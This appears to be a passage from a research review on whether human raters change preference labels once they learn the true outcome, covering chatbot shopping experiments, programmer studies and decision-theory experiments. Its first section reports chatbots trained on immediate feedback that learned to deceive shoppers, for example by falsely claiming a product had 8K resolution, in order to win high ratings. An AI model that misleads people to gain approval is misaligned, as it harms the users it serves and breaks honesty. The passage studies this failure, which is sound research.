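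For the experiment with people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies, and paid each of them $1.10 for about five minutes. Each participant went through one of ten shopping scenarios with one of two chatbots. Each scenario had 20 participants, ten randomly assigned to each chatbot.

Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, but they were trained on different feedback. For the immediate-feedback chatbot, the evaluator compared conversations as soon as they ended. For the hindsight chatbot, the evaluator learned whether the purchased product met the customer's requirement before comparing the conversations.

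A participant saw three products with their features hidden and received a requirement, such as a television that must have 8K resolution. The participant could ask the chatbot about the feature, ask about the price, or say they were ready to decide. The chatbot gave replies that the researchers had generated beforehand. After a second chance to ask, the participant bought one of the products or left with nothing, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Only buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again before buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. Liang and colleagues call the share of returns the regret rate.

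| | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the reveal | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the reveal | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True utility (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two groups were about equally satisfied after the conversation. After the reveal, the average rating of the immediate-feedback chatbot fell by more than a point, far more than chance would explain (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹), while the hindsight chatbot's rating barely changed (p = 0.90). The standard deviation of the immediate-feedback chatbot's ratings also rose from 0.94 to 1.55, as one would expect if some buyers learned they had been misled and others learned their purchase was fine. The average fall among buyers was probably larger than the table suggests, because people who bought nothing had no purchase outcome to react to.

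### What the participants were judging

This is good evidence that people withdraw approval when they learn of a bad outcome, but the design limits what we can conclude about their values, because participants didn't choose the requirement. Someone who doesn't care about 8K resolution still had to shop as if it were essential, and the second rating shows that such people hold a chatbot to a goal they were assigned. Participants also didn't end up owning a television or losing money on one. Real buyers might be angrier, or might decide that the picture is good enough and keep the set.

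One advantage of the requirement is that the researchers set it themselves, so they knew exactly what counted as failure. In a reveal study on ordinary preference labels, researchers would have to guess whether a rater wanted accuracy or charm.

The ratings aren't preference labels either, since each participant rated one chatbot rather than comparing two. The decision to return a product is the closest thing in the study to a reversal. The participants who bought nothing can't serve as a control group, because they chose not to buy and Liang and colleagues don't report their ratings separately.

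### How many of the purchases went wrong

Interpreting a regret rate of 0.64 requires knowing how many purchases failed the requirement. Liang and colleagues don't report this, even in the appendices, but their figures for true utility allow a rough estimate. A participant scores 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. The score for buying a product that meets it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a participant who buys the cheapest one scores 1.

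Let f be the share of participants whose purchase failed, s the share whose purchase succeeded, and u the score of a successful purchase. For the immediate-feedback chatbot the mean is −0.16 and the standard deviation 0.87, so

s × (average of u) − f = −0.16

s × (average of u²) + f = 0.87² + 0.16² ≈ 0.78.

If every successful buyer found the cheapest suitable product, u is always 1. Solving the equations then gives f ≈ 0.47 and s ≈ 0.31. The remaining 0.22 bought nothing, so 60 percent of purchases failed. If instead everyone bought something, f is about 0.52 and the successful buyers must have overpaid. The true failure rate must lie between these cases, at 52 to 60 percent of purchases. The same calculation for the hindsight chatbot, with a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.60, gives a failure rate of at most about 15 percent.

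Both ceilings are below the regret rates of 64 and 23 percent. If the researchers calculated utility as they define it, some buyers returned products that met the requirement. These buyers made at least a third of the returns in the hindsight group, even if everyone who bought an unsuitable product also returned it. Perhaps they suspected that a cheaper product would have done, or were tempted by the free return. Each group had at most 100 buyers, so this involves only a few people. But it is a reason not to read the regret rate as the share of buyers the chatbot misled.

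### What training on hindsight changed

People supplied the ratings in this experiment but did not help train the two chatbots. Collecting thousands of comparisons from shoppers who had lived with their purchases would have been slow and expensive, so Liang and colleagues used another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to simulate the customer and the outcome of the purchase, and to judge which of two shops had given better service. They collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training and 1,000 for checking progress in each of three settings (shopping, restaurants and online courses). The immediate-feedback chatbot is therefore a stand-in for one trained on human labels.

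As a test of the substitute judge, people compared two shops in ten of the training scenarios, with 30 people per scenario. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. That is encouraging, but ten out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70 percent. Majority voting also hides the individual raters who were fooled when most were not, and they matter in a study of rater mistakes.

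Training Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, on immediate feedback made the simulated customers more satisfied but left them worse off. With a reward model and reinforcement learning, satisfaction ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, reached 0.97, while true utility fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback instead gave ratings of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. Training directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, produced a similar pattern but less harm, with a true utility of −0.51 for immediate feedback.

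One of the printed conversations shows how the chatbot got its ratings. A customer needed an 8K television and wanted the cheapest one. Options A and C both had 8K, at $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but the shop's information didn't give its resolution. After training on immediate feedback, the chatbot wrote that B "still has an 8K resolution", and the customer bought it. After training on hindsight, the chatbot recommended C.

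Hindsight training also had a flaw, because the evaluator learned nothing about the products that the customer had not bought. In another printed conversation, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two qualify, at $950 and $770. The hindsight chatbot wrote that the $950 model was the only one, and the customer bought it. That purchase scores 770/950, or about 0.81, on the study's measure. The customer overpaid by $180 but would have had nothing to complain about after the reveal, which did not cover the cheaper model. Training on labels given after a reveal does not correct errors that the reveal fails to expose.

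The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. When the chatbot's own small model predicted them instead of the much larger one, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This supports the researchers' explanation that hindsight helps mainly because the prediction no longer depends on what the chatbot told the customer.

The training also had some effect outside shopping. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains made-up information. On its general-knowledge questions, the original Llama-3-8B was right 57 percent of the time. Training on immediate feedback from the shopping conversations lowered this to 50 percent, no better than guessing, while training on hindsight feedback left it at 58 percent. On summaries, the figures were 58, 51 and 60 percent. Rewarding the model for misleading shoppers appears to have made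 it worse at recognising falsehoods elsewhere, whereas hindsight training mostly avoided this decline and improved accuracy only slightly.

### Why the rate depends on the model

Participants were randomly assigned to one of the two chatbots, and both groups worked through the same ten scenarios, so the difference between 0.64 and 0.23 came from the chatbots' answers. One chatbot's answers led people to make unsuitable purchases much more often, so more of them had reason to regret what they bought.

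A reversal rate therefore depends on both how often the chosen answers contain an error and how readily people withdraw a choice once they know. Suppose raters withdraw a choice 80 percent of the time when they learn that the answer contains a serious error, and never otherwise. If half the answers they chose contain one, the reversal rate is 40 percent. If a tenth do, it is 8 percent, even though the raters are equally careful and hold the same values in both cases.

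For this reason a company can't measure its workforce's reversal rate once and apply it to every later dataset. The rate holds for those raters judging that model's answers to that kind of question. It is also likely to change during training, and it may rise. A more capable model may make fewer errors, but a model trained on labels given before the truth is known may learn to make errors that raters don't notice. In the simulations by Liang and colleagues, satisfaction kept rising as true utility fell, so the first ratings would not have revealed the decline. A developer would need to repeat the reveal on new answers during training.

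The first judgment can also become less informative even if raters do nothing differently. Among people who used the hindsight chatbot, those who gave higher ratings before the reveal tended to have made better purchases (p = 5 × 10⁻⁴). Among those who used the immediate-feedback chatbot, ratings before the reveal were not significantly related to how good the purchases were (p = 0.47).

### Programmers who preferred wrong answers

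In a third study, the researchers interviewed participants but did not ask them for a second choice. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The study used the free 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, so the error rates are now only of historical interest. The researchers had already checked the answers to the eight questions and found that ChatGPT had got five wrong.

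Participants had 20 minutes and could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they couldn't open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They rated each answer for correctness and other qualities, then picked the one they preferred. Each participant completed about five questions, which gave 56 pairs.

Participants failed to recognise 39 percent of the incorrect answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35 percent of the time, and 77 percent of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers, or 63 percent, were incorrect, so most of the preferred ones would probably have been incorrect even if participants had chosen at random. With only about 20 choices in favour of ChatGPT, the difference between 63 and 77 percent could easily be chance. (The counts are approximate because the published percentages don't convert exactly into whole choices out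 of 56.) There is no sign that participants chose ChatGPT mainly when it was right.

In the interviews, the researchers went through the answers with each participant and asked those who had overlooked an error why they had missed it. Seven of the 12 cited the logical, thorough and readable explanations. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although participants' ratings of how well they knew a topic were not significantly related to the errors they missed. Ten said their preference depended mainly on correctness. Many of them would probably have taken back their choice of a wrong answer, but Kabir and colleagues do not describe a second vote.

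The researchers could have started on this question with the data they had, because each participant rated ChatGPT's answer for correctness before choosing. They could have counted the preferred wrong answers that participants had rated correct, which may be mistakes, and those that participants had rated incorrect, which would be trade-offs. The published results give the overlooked errors and the preferences separately, so readers can't tell how much they overlap.

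### Votes cast after running the code

Anyone can find out what a program does by running it. In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a public website for comparing programs this way. A visitor asks for a program, such as a travel-planning page or a small game, and two unnamed models write one each. The site runs both and shows the results side by side once both are ready. The visitor can click through the programs and edit the code before voting. Over five months the site recorded about 14,000 conversations. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two rounds and in which the code had run.

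They argue that people often misjudge code they have only read, and give the example of two versions of a photo gallery. The code for both looks sensible, but one produces a much better page. The point is convincing, but the votes can't show how often running the code changes someone's mind, because the site doesn't ask for a vote before the code runs.

The nearest evidence comes from AI judges. Zhuo and colleagues gave 15 models the same conversations and measured how often each chose the same option as the human voter, with ties allowed, first with the code alone and then with the results of running it, such as screenshots. Thirteen models agreed with people more often when they had the results. Agreement for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 54.6 to 63.8 percent. Two InternVL3 models got worse, and the larger one fell from 57.3 to 46.8 percent. The gains were largest for diagrams and games, where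 much of the quality is visible only on the screen, and smaller for logic and algorithm problems.

This suggests that the results contain information that mattered to the voters. We can't infer from it how often people would reverse their preferences after seeing the results, because people may be better or worse than these models at imagining what code will do. Even the judges that were given the results disagreed with the human vote more than a third of the time in most cases, so much of what influenced the voters was missing from the screenshots or was a matter of taste.

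Adding a first vote to such a site would take little work. Visitors would read the two programs, choose one, run both and choose again. The outcome would depend less on luck than most, since a button that does nothing for one visitor will usually do nothing for the next. But running a program also shows how it looks, and a visitor might switch to the better-looking program without having found an error in the other. The site would therefore also have to ask whether each program did what the visitor had requested. Some visitors would leave before the second vote, and some would read the code less carefully because they knew they were about to see it run.

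A brief search in October 2026 found no newer study that shows raters a verified answer after they have chosen and then records a second vote, though the search was far from exhaustive and such studies may exist. In a related study, *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), people with degrees in science or engineering compared two answers while able to see the correct answer. They put correctness first and considered length, fluency and politeness only when the two were otherwise equal. Each person voted only once, already knowing the correct answer, so the study couldn't measure which labels people would have changed after learning it.

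## What economists found when people were shown that their choices break a rule they accept

Since the 1960s, economists and psychologists have run experiments in which they show people that their choices break a rule and then let them choose again. The rules are the axioms of rational choice, which decision theorists proposed as requirements for any sensible person's choices. People often break them, and theorists disagree about whether these people have made a mistake they would correct if they noticed it, or want something the axioms leave out. The painkiller label example raised the same question about a wrong dose.

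The best-known clash came at a conference in Paris in 1952. The French economist Maurice Allais gave some hypothetical gambles to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was working on the axioms, and Savage's answers broke one of them. Allais thought such answers were reasonable. Savage reconsidered, changed his mind, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck use this remark as the epigraph to *When Choices Are Mistakes*.

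### Ten dollars for certain

One pair of questions in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix shows the kind of choice that Allais and Savage disagreed about. People choose between lotteries 1 and 2, and separately between lotteries 3 and 4.

| | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 1: $10 for certain | 2: 80% chance of $13.50, otherwise nothing |
| Second question | 3: 25% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | 4: 20% chance of $13.50, otherwise nothing |

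Many people choose lottery 1 because it is certain. In the second question, neither lottery is certain and the chances of winning look similar, so many of the same people choose lottery 4 for its bigger prize.

Choosing 1 and 4 breaks the independence axiom. According to this axiom, someone who prefers lottery p to lottery q should also prefer a mixture of p with any third lottery r to the same mixture of q with r. If p ≻ q means that the person prefers p to q, and λ is a probability above zero, then

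p ≻ q implies λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r.

Here λ is one quarter and r pays nothing. This is like drawing one of four tickets from a hat when three are worthless. The fourth lets the player play lottery 1 or lottery 2, whichever they named beforehand. Naming lottery 1 gives a 25 percent chance of $10, which is lottery 3. Naming lottery 2 gives a 20 percent chance (a quarter of 80 percent) of $13.50, which is lottery 4. The player's decision matters only if they draw the fourth ticket, and then it is the same choice as in the first question.

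No way of valuing the money makes the two choices consistent. Let u(x) be the value a person puts on x dollars, with u(0) = 0. Preferring lottery 1 means that u(10) > 0.8 × u(13.50). Preferring lottery 4 means that 0.2 × u(13.50) > 0.25 × u(10), and multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 × u(13.50) > u(10), which contradicts the first inequality.

Still, someone could defend these choices as a way to avoid regret. A person who turns down a certain $10 and wins nothing will regret it, because they know exactly what they gave up. A person who wins nothing in lottery 4 has less reason for regret, since they would probably have won nothing in lottery 3 either. The axiom ignores this difference between the two questions, which matters to anyone who cares about avoiding that regret.

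### Conversation, then written advice

MacCrimmon (1968) gave people choices that tend to produce violations, discussed the results with them, and let them revise their answers. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) re-examine this research and criticise the early studies for small samples, weak or missing payment, and discussions that had little structure or that the experimenter guided. Nielsen and Rehbeck add that people may change a choice out of embarrassment when an expert explains the rule they have broken.

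Slovic and Tversky (1974) used written arguments instead. Participants chose between gambles like those of Allais, then read advice arguing for and against the axiom. Few changed their choices. Embarrassment doesn't explain that result, but the study had only 29 participants and the money was hypothetical, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. With 29 people, an observed revision rate of 20 percent could easily be off by 15 percentage points. People with nothing to win may also have seen little point in reconsidering.

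Humphrey and Kruse returned to the question in papers of 2024 and 2025, using larger samples and real payment. They showed participants arguments against their own choices, so people who had obeyed the axiom read a case for breaking it. Bayle and colleagues point out that the violations again persisted. The arguments did change some people's choices, but in the 2024 experiment about as many people switched from obeying the axiom to breaking it as switched the other way. If Humphrey and Kruse had shown people only the case for the axiom, they would have seen only the switches towards it and could have mistaken persuasion for the correction of errors.

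### Paying people to accept a rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested which rules people accepted before anyone told them they had broken one. They presented 18 rules, using coloured circles to stand for unknown lotteries that could pay up to $30. For each rule, participants decided whether the rule should determine their choices or they should choose for themselves. They had to wait at least 30 seconds before answering.

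Suppose a participant accepts transitivity, and the dice select that decision for payment. If the participant chooses lottery p over q and then q over r, the experimenters apply the rule and pay out p rather than r without asking. A participant who had declined transitivity would choose between p and r directly. Anyone who expects to want an exception should therefore decline the rule.

Between 82 and 90 percent of participants accepted each of the six standard axioms. They then answered 33 lottery questions, which Nielsen and Rehbeck modelled on questions that had produced many violations in earlier studies. People who had accepted an axiom followed it no better than people who had declined it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

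Participants then reviewed 468 conflicts between the rules they had accepted and their lottery choices. For each one, the screen showed the choice that followed from the rule.

| Axiom | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to comply | Dropped the axiom | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | The lottery chosen from three is still chosen when one of the others is gone | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
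| Stochastic dominance | Choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | If p beats q and q beats r, p beats r | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
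| Consistency | Make the same choice when the same question returns | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining few percent, people made some other combination of changes. On the pair of questions about $10 and $13.50, 37 people had accepted the independence axiom but chosen lotteries that broke it. Eleven changed their choices to comply, four dropped the axiom, 21 kept both the axiom and their choices, and one changed choices but still broke the axiom.

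Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47 percent as mistaken lottery choices and the 13 percent as mistaken endorsements of a rule. The 47 percent depends heavily on the mix of questions. Of the 468 conflicts, 194 involved dominance, and people seldom changed their lottery choices in those. If each axiom counted equally, the figure would be 57 percent. Since the researchers picked questions likely to cause violations, neither number measures how often people make mistakes in ordinary life.

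For the consistency questions, Nielsen and Rehbeck deliberately used pairs of lotteries that people find almost equally attractive. Someone who picks a different one each time may not mind which they get. Such a person loses nothing by making the two answers match, so the 79 percent who did so may not have regretted anything.

People who kept both the rule and the choices that broke it are harder to interpret. Some may believe that a good rule can have exceptions. Others were probably tired. Participants left 31 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given axiom and 40 percent at their last, a difference that could be chance. In another version of the experiment, where people paid $1 to choose for themselves, the figure rose from 33 to 65 percent, which is too large a rise to be chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck also asked people to rank an extra dollar against having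 their revised choices count. Fewer than half, 46 percent, were willing to give up the dollar for at least one axiom.

### Would they have accepted any rule?

High acceptance of the axioms is weak evidence that people agree with them if people accept any rule an experimenter proposes, so Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each of the six axioms with a control that looked the same on the screen but prescribed the opposite choice. The control for transitivity, for instance, prescribes r over p for anyone who prefers p to q and q to r. The other six of the 18 rules were meaningless distractors, which made the pairs of opposites harder to notice.

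On average, participants accepted 11 percent of the control axioms and about 85 percent of the real ones, so most people were clearly reading the rules before they agreed to them. In the appendix's breakdown by person, 65 percent of the 110 participants accepted no control axioms and 23 percent accepted exactly one. Sixty percent accepted all six real axioms, including 39 percent who accepted no controls. One person accepted all 12 rules, and another accepted only the six controls.

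Control axioms also show how often people change their lotteries just to satisfy a rule on the screen. In 124 conflicts with control axioms, participants changed their lotteries to comply 20 percent of the time and dropped the rule 35 percent of the time. In conflicts with the real axioms, they changed their lotteries 47 percent of the time and dropped the rule 13 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that people were not merely following whatever rule they were shown, at least when all the axioms are taken together.

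The evidence is much weaker for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated that part of the study online with 500 people, of whom 75 percent accepted independence and 25 percent accepted its opposite.

| Rule and setting | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to comply | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
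| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Online, people responded to conflicts with independence almost exactly as they did to conflicts with the opposite rule, which was designed to be unappealing. In both cases, they changed their choices to follow the rule in 31 percent of conflicts, so the figure for independence can't be taken as a count of corrected mistakes. Participants who scored below average on a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer were about twice as likely to change their lotteries as to drop independence (36 against 17 percent). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that these correlations have several possible explanations, one of which is that less reflective people defer to the rule.

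Bayle and colleagues checked the laboratory results one axiom at a time. They reproduced the published numbers from the original data and code, and confirmed that people prefer the standard axioms to the controls. But they found robust evidence for only two axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, that people revise more readily towards the real axiom than towards its opposite. They then ran a new preregistered online experiment with 451 people on irrelevant alternatives alone, which confirmed the original pattern with smaller effects.

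They suspect that people often fail to see how they have broken the more complicated axioms, even after an explanation. That fits independence and dominance but fits consistency poorly, because consistency is one of the simplest rules. The more likely problem with consistency is too little data, since the original study had only seven conflicts with the control for consistency, too few to show a difference even if there was one.

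### Smaller steps and repeated chances

To deal with the complexity, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) divided independence into six simpler axioms in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. Each axiom says that a person should make the same choice when a problem appears in two forms. Participants saw their two answers together and decided whether it made sense for the answers to differ, so they never had to understand an abstract rule.

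In the experiment, 596 Cornell students made hypothetical choices about retirement investments. In one version, a plan gives a 50 percent chance of $150,000 a year to live on and a 25 percent chance each of $108,000 and $52,000. A riskier plan gives a 25 percent chance of $225,000, a 50 percent chance of $108,000 and a 25 percent chance of $52,000. One screen showed these final odds, and another showed the same two plans as a sequence of even chances. Of the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, 26 percent had initially chosen differently on the two kinds of screen.

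When Benjamin and colleagues showed these 237 students pairs of answers that disagreed, the students revised 46.0 percent of the pairs. They revised only 1.9 percent of the pairs that already agreed, which the researchers had included as placebos. Students whose answers already agreed probably had firmer preferences to begin with, which may explain part of the gap. By the end of the second session, the average rate of inconsistency had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 percent. Circular rankings, in which someone prefers p to q, q to r and r to p, had fallen from 38.1 to 5.3 percent of the possible cases.

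Students correcting their mistakes may not explain all of that decline. Each session gave them two rounds of chances to resolve their inconsistencies, so a student who kept two different answers would soon see them again. Some may have made their answers agree because the researchers seemed to expect it. The students also averaged about 21 years old, and no retirement money was at stake.

Benjamin and colleagues found no reduction over either session in violations of one of the six axioms, which makes it less likely that students were simply agreeing to everything. Under this axiom, a choice should not depend on whether the person knows what else could have happened earlier. An investor who has just missed a much better result may choose differently from one who never knew of it, and may see nothing wrong with that.

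Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how the revisions affected measured attitudes to risk. The variance of the errors in people's choices fell by 70 percent, but people's average caution did not clearly change, although that estimate was imprecise. Most of the errors therefore seem to have been scatter around each person's preference, which makes them different from an oversight that many raters share.

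### Where the figure of 70 percent comes from

Herweg and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. According to their summary, roughly 70 percent of axiom violations with a clear interpretation were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes. They changed the experiment because they thought the original favoured the axioms. It showed people absurd control rules, which could make the standard ones look better, and it asked only those who had accepted an axiom to revise.

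Their 237 participants, mainly students in Bonn, saw four axioms and no controls. The researchers called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. They also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each would pay on the same random draw, and therefore what they might regret. At the end, participants reviewed all their choices relevant to an axiom together, including those that had obeyed it. Acceptance ranged from 83 percent for dominance to 40 percent for branch independence.

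With 237 people and four axioms, the study has 948 records of how one person dealt with one axiom. The published percentages convert into these counts:

| What the person did | Label | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the axiom before and after the review | Consistent | 561 |
| Broke it, then changed lotteries to comply and finally endorsed the axiom | Mistake | 73 |
| Broke it, still broke it after the review and finally declined the axiom | Intentional | 167 |
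| Anything else | Unclear | 147 |

The figure of roughly 70 percent comes from 167 records labelled as intentional out of 240 labelled as either intentional or a mistake. Of all 380 records in which people initially broke an axiom, 44 percent were clearly intentional by this definition, 19 percent were clear mistakes, and 37 percent were unclear. The figure also doesn't cover independence, which Herweg and colleagues did not test.

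Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from which participants they counted. When Herweg and colleagues kept only the people who had accepted an axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the share of clear cases that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom.

| Axiom | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, people who first accepted the axiom |
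|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Both ways of counting are defensible. Counting everyone shows how widely the transitivity axiom appeals, and counting only those who accepted it shows whether they want to follow it. People who never accepted it break no commitment of their own by making circular choices, so they have nothing to correct. "Intentional" is a strong label for some of these records, though. Most came from people who had declined the axiom at the start and did not change their minds about it. They may have rejected it after careful thought, but they may also have misunderstood it or wanted to finish.

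The results for dominance are a reason for caution about that label. In one question, two lotteries each offered a 20 percent chance of €30. The first also offered a 42 percent chance of €9, and the second a 38 percent chance of €9. Otherwise, both paid nothing. The first is plainly better, yet 52 percent of participants broke dominance in at least one of two such questions. When another 112 people saw the amounts listed in increasing order, none did.

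People may have overlooked which lottery was better because the original displays scattered the amounts. Or the ordered list may have hidden a real reason for choosing the second lottery, because it no longer showed that on some draws the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, some people who kept their choice after the review were still making a mistake, and the researchers counted their choices as deliberate.

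### From axioms to dosages

Researchers who study raters could ask them to commit to a rule first, so that they say what they value before they have a choice to defend. Before seeing any answers, the painkiller rater could accept or decline a standing instruction to switch their label if the answer they choose turns out to contain a dangerous error and the other does not. The developer would then follow any instruction the rater had accepted, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck used accepted axioms to determine what people were paid.

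Control rules would work here too. A few raters could see the opposite instruction, which switches a label to the answer with the dangerous error. Anyone who accepts it is probably not reading, so the share who do indicates how much to trust the other acceptances. Judging by the online experiment, that share could be substantial. Researchers should also let raters drop the rule when a conflict appears.

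The independence axiom is a norm, so a person can understand it perfectly and still reject it without being wrong about anything. Raters don't have that option with a fact, such as the maximum dose of a painkiller. They may doubt the leaflet or misread the correction, but rejecting the correction does not make a double dose safe. They are still free to reject the claim that a wrong dose matters more than clear writing.

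A fact also shows which choice to reconsider, as the leaflet does by counting against answer A and in favour of B. An axiom usually doesn't show this. Someone who chose lotteries 1 and 4 can satisfy independence equally well by switching to 1 and 3 or to 2 and 4.

The revision rates from the lottery experiments don't carry over to raters. People in those experiments had all the odds and prizes in front of them from the start but missed how their choices fitted together, whereas the painkiller rater is missing a piece of information. A doubled dose is far easier to grasp than independence, so raters might correct themselves more often than the 34 percent rate in the laboratory. But most of the lottery players were choosing for their own money, and a rater usually judges an answer for a stranger and may care less.

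Keeping both also means something different for raters. A person who accepts independence without exceptions and still insists on lotteries 1 and 4 contradicts themselves, but a rater who agrees that A's dose is wrong and still prefers A does not, unless they have also accepted that accuracy comes first.

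## Changes of mind that are not corrections

A rater may switch to Answer B after reading the correction because they care about safe doses. But raters also switch because they had no firm preference, the correction sounds official, they guess that the researcher wants them to, or a bad result makes Answer A look worse than it was. Some raters who care about the dose keep Answer A because they have already said they prefer it. A study needs to estimate how much each of these affects the reversal rate.

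### How often raters change with nothing new

The closest match to ordinary preference labelling is the three-day retest of ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The researchers split the results by how strong the first preference was.

| First choice | Preferred the same answer three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% |
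| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

Random choices would match in 17 or more of 29 comparisons nearly a quarter of the time, so the "slightly better" choices may contain very little information. With so few comparisons, the gap between the first two rows could also be due to chance. The remaining 32 percent may overstate the reversals, because participants who moved to "about the same" also counted as having changed.

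In a second study, people judged their own labels after a longer gap. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first made the second true, false or neither. They could give a pair more than one label, and they explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and explanations without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 89 percent.

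The annotators withdrew or doubted only 11 percent, although they had waited much longer than the participants in the three-day retest. One likely reason is that approving an old label is easier than choosing again, since an annotator can find an explanation sensible even if they would no longer choose that label. The annotators were also master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, and each had spent about 26 hours on the first round. Even so, on 188 of the 500 items, at least one label lost the support of everyone who had given it.

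The 11 percent isn't a pure baseline either, because the annotators read each other's explanations in the second round. In one item, they read that newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" each and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator first called this a contradiction because the text gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5. In the second round that annotator rejected the label, while two of the other three accepted it. By then the annotator had read a colleague's point that the text mentions only how low the price may be, not how high, and if that point was convincing, the change was a correction.

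Researchers therefore can't use either figure as the baseline change rate for a reveal study. They have to measure that rate with the same raters, pairs, question and delay.

### Labels with no preference behind them

A retest measures how often people change their answers, but not why. Leaving ties aside, suppose every participant has a stable preference and each judgment independently reports it correctly with probability q. Two judgments agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². With q = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the agreement rate in the three-day retest.

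An agreement rate of 0.68 could also arise if a share s of the choices expressed a perfectly stable preference and the rest were coin flips. The rate would then be s + (1 − s)/2, which equals 0.68 when s = 0.36. In that case, 64 percent of the labels would reflect no preference, whereas on the first account everyone has a preference and sometimes chooses against it by mistake.

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should take the second possibility seriously. It draws on a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on many issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were almost unrelated. Converse called such answers non-attitudes. The respondents had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In the paper's notation, a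 rater's preference between two answers can be 0, 1 or ∅ (no preference), but the interface always records a 0 or a 1.

The researchers looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset of scores from 1 to 100 for chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes because they could see no plausible basis for a preference.

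They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, with scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Four cases looked like careless reading or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

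The 25 cases are 57 percent of the 44, but we can't infer from them what share of all labels reflect no preference, because the researchers selected only inconsistent scores. The researchers also assigned the categories from their own reading and acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same in the data.

Ghafouri and colleagues also analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They scored each person's inconsistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. When the researchers excluded the people with high inconsistency scores, the majority verdict of harmful or not harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. This figure describes how much the verdicts depend on whose ratings are counted, but readers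 could easily mistake it for the share of empty labels.

An appendix gives counts instead. In simulated panels of five, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6 percent. The consistency measure is also debatable, because a theme can include both mild and severe prompts. An annotator who sensibly scores one at 20 and the other at 90 will look inconsistent.

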